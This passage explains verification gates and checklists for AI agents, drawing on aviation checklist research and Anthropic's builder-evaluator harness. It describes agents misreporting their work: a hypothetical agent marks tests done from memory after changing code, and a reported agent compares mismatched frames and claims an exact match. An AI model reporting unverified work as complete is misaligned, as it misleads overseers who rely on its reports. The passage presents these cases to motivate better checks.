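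A gate also needs a limit on failed attempts. In *Math Foundation Formalization Agent*, a failed check sends the agent back with feedback, but if the agent tries to stop three times in a row without passing, the run ends as a failure. Without a limit, an agent with an impossible item could keep working, and spending money, indefinitely.

### Agreeing on "done" before the work starts

Some requirements, such as a usable level editor for a game, are too broad for a single test. Anthropic dealt with this by having a builder agent propose what it would make in the next sprint, and how to verify it, before any coding began. An evaluator agent reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. The sprint for the level editor had 27 criteria.

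The evaluator then clicked through the running application as a user would and checked the database behind it. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the sprint failed if any grade fell below a fixed threshold. The builder received a description of each fault. The evaluator was too lenient at first, so an Anthropic engineer spent several rounds comparing its judgments with their own and revising its instructions.

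In a comparison using one request for a game maker, a single agent built an application whose characters did not respond to the controls. The full harness built a playable game at more than 20 times the cost, but it also had a planner, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone. A later run, for the music program, took about four hours and cost $124. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the evaluation to the end of the build and found it unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably on its own.

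### How good is the evidence?

Few of these measures have had a controlled test of their own:

| Measure | Evidence that it helps | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical items first, separate items, spoken values | Observed flights and incident reports | Splitting items lengthens the list |
| Electronic list that keeps track of open items | Simulator experiments | Slower than paper in one experiment |
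| Items closed by sensors | Boeing's simulator study, service experience and accident estimates | Pilots may look at the controls less |
| Software that blocks an agent's wrong steps | Controlled experiments, including the small robot study | A mistake in the software can block a correct step |
| Gate that names missing items | A controlled comparison that changed several features at once | Cannot name an item that is not on its list |
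| Agreed criteria and a separate evaluator | Anthropic's account of a few projects | More than 20 times the cost in one comparison |

Airlines also pay for training and software updates, and Myers notes that US rules still require a paper copy on board. Veillette found that some pilots preferred paper because the electronic list took up space on a small display or did not match their operator's approved version.

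### A release list, before and after

Suppose an agent has to release version 2.4 of the website with the password-reset page. The left column shows the kind of list that agents and people often write. Each rewritten item describes a state that someone else can observe.

| Vague item | Rewritten item | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests | All 412 tests pass on the exact commit due for release | The test server's record |
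| Update version | The program and the release label both show 2.4 | A script that compares them |
| Back up data | A backup less than an hour old loads into a spare database with the right number of records | The backup program |
| Prepare database | The test copy of the database has every table and column the new code needs | A script that queries the copy |
| Write release notes | Every change since version 2.3 has an entry | A script that lists changes without one |
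| Check site | A test user can reset a password and log in on the live site | A separate evaluator, just after release |

The agent runs all the tests on commit A, and they pass. It then tidies the login code, which creates commit B and accidentally stops some older accounts from logging in. It ticks "run tests" because it remembers the earlier result.

| What the agent does next | With the vague list | With the rewritten list |
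|---|---|---|
| Marks the tests as completed | The item closes | The item stays open, because the server has no result for commit B |
| Tries to release | The faulty version goes live | The harness refuses and names the open item |
| Runs the tests on commit B | Does not happen | Two tests fail, and the item stays open |
| Fixes the code and tests commit C | Does not happen | All 412 pass, and the server closes the item |

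With the vague list, the agent could load the home page and tick "check site" without finding the fault. An agent in a later session would see six completed items and have no reason to repeat the tests. The rewritten list stops the error before release, and requiring 412 tests also catches a command that reports success after running none. But someone has to write and maintain the scripts, and update the number whenever the tests change.

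### What the rewritten list still misses

The rewritten list has no item about the server's log. If the log still records secret password-reset links, all six items can be correctly marked done and the release will still expose those links. A gate cannot detect the missing item, since it only checks the work against the items on the list. Someone who knows the system has to review the list itself, preferably before the work starts.

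A test can also check the wrong thing. Suppose the agent misreads the limit of five attempts an hour as fifty and writes both the code and the test with that limit. The test makes 51 attempts, confirms that the site refuses the last one, and passes, so there is a genuine record of a pass for code that is wrong. *Bounded Loops* warns that when a model writes both the work and the check, it can make the same mistake in both.

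*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports on an agent running on Kimi K3 that was building a simulated game console and had to devise its own test of whether two versions produced the same picture. When a difference remained, the agent compared frame 60 from one version with frame 40 from the other, found no difference, and took this as proof of an exact match. The agent scored zero, while the same model in another harness fixed the remaining fault and got full marks.

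Checks can also lose their value as the software around them changes. *Bounded Loops* points out that people complain when an outdated check rejects good work, but not when it stops catching bad work. It proposes periodically running a fixed set of faulty examples through the check to see how many it still rejects. Dismukes and Berman suggest a similar exercise for pilots, in which an instructor secretly asks one pilot to make a mistake during simulator training and sees whether the other catches it.
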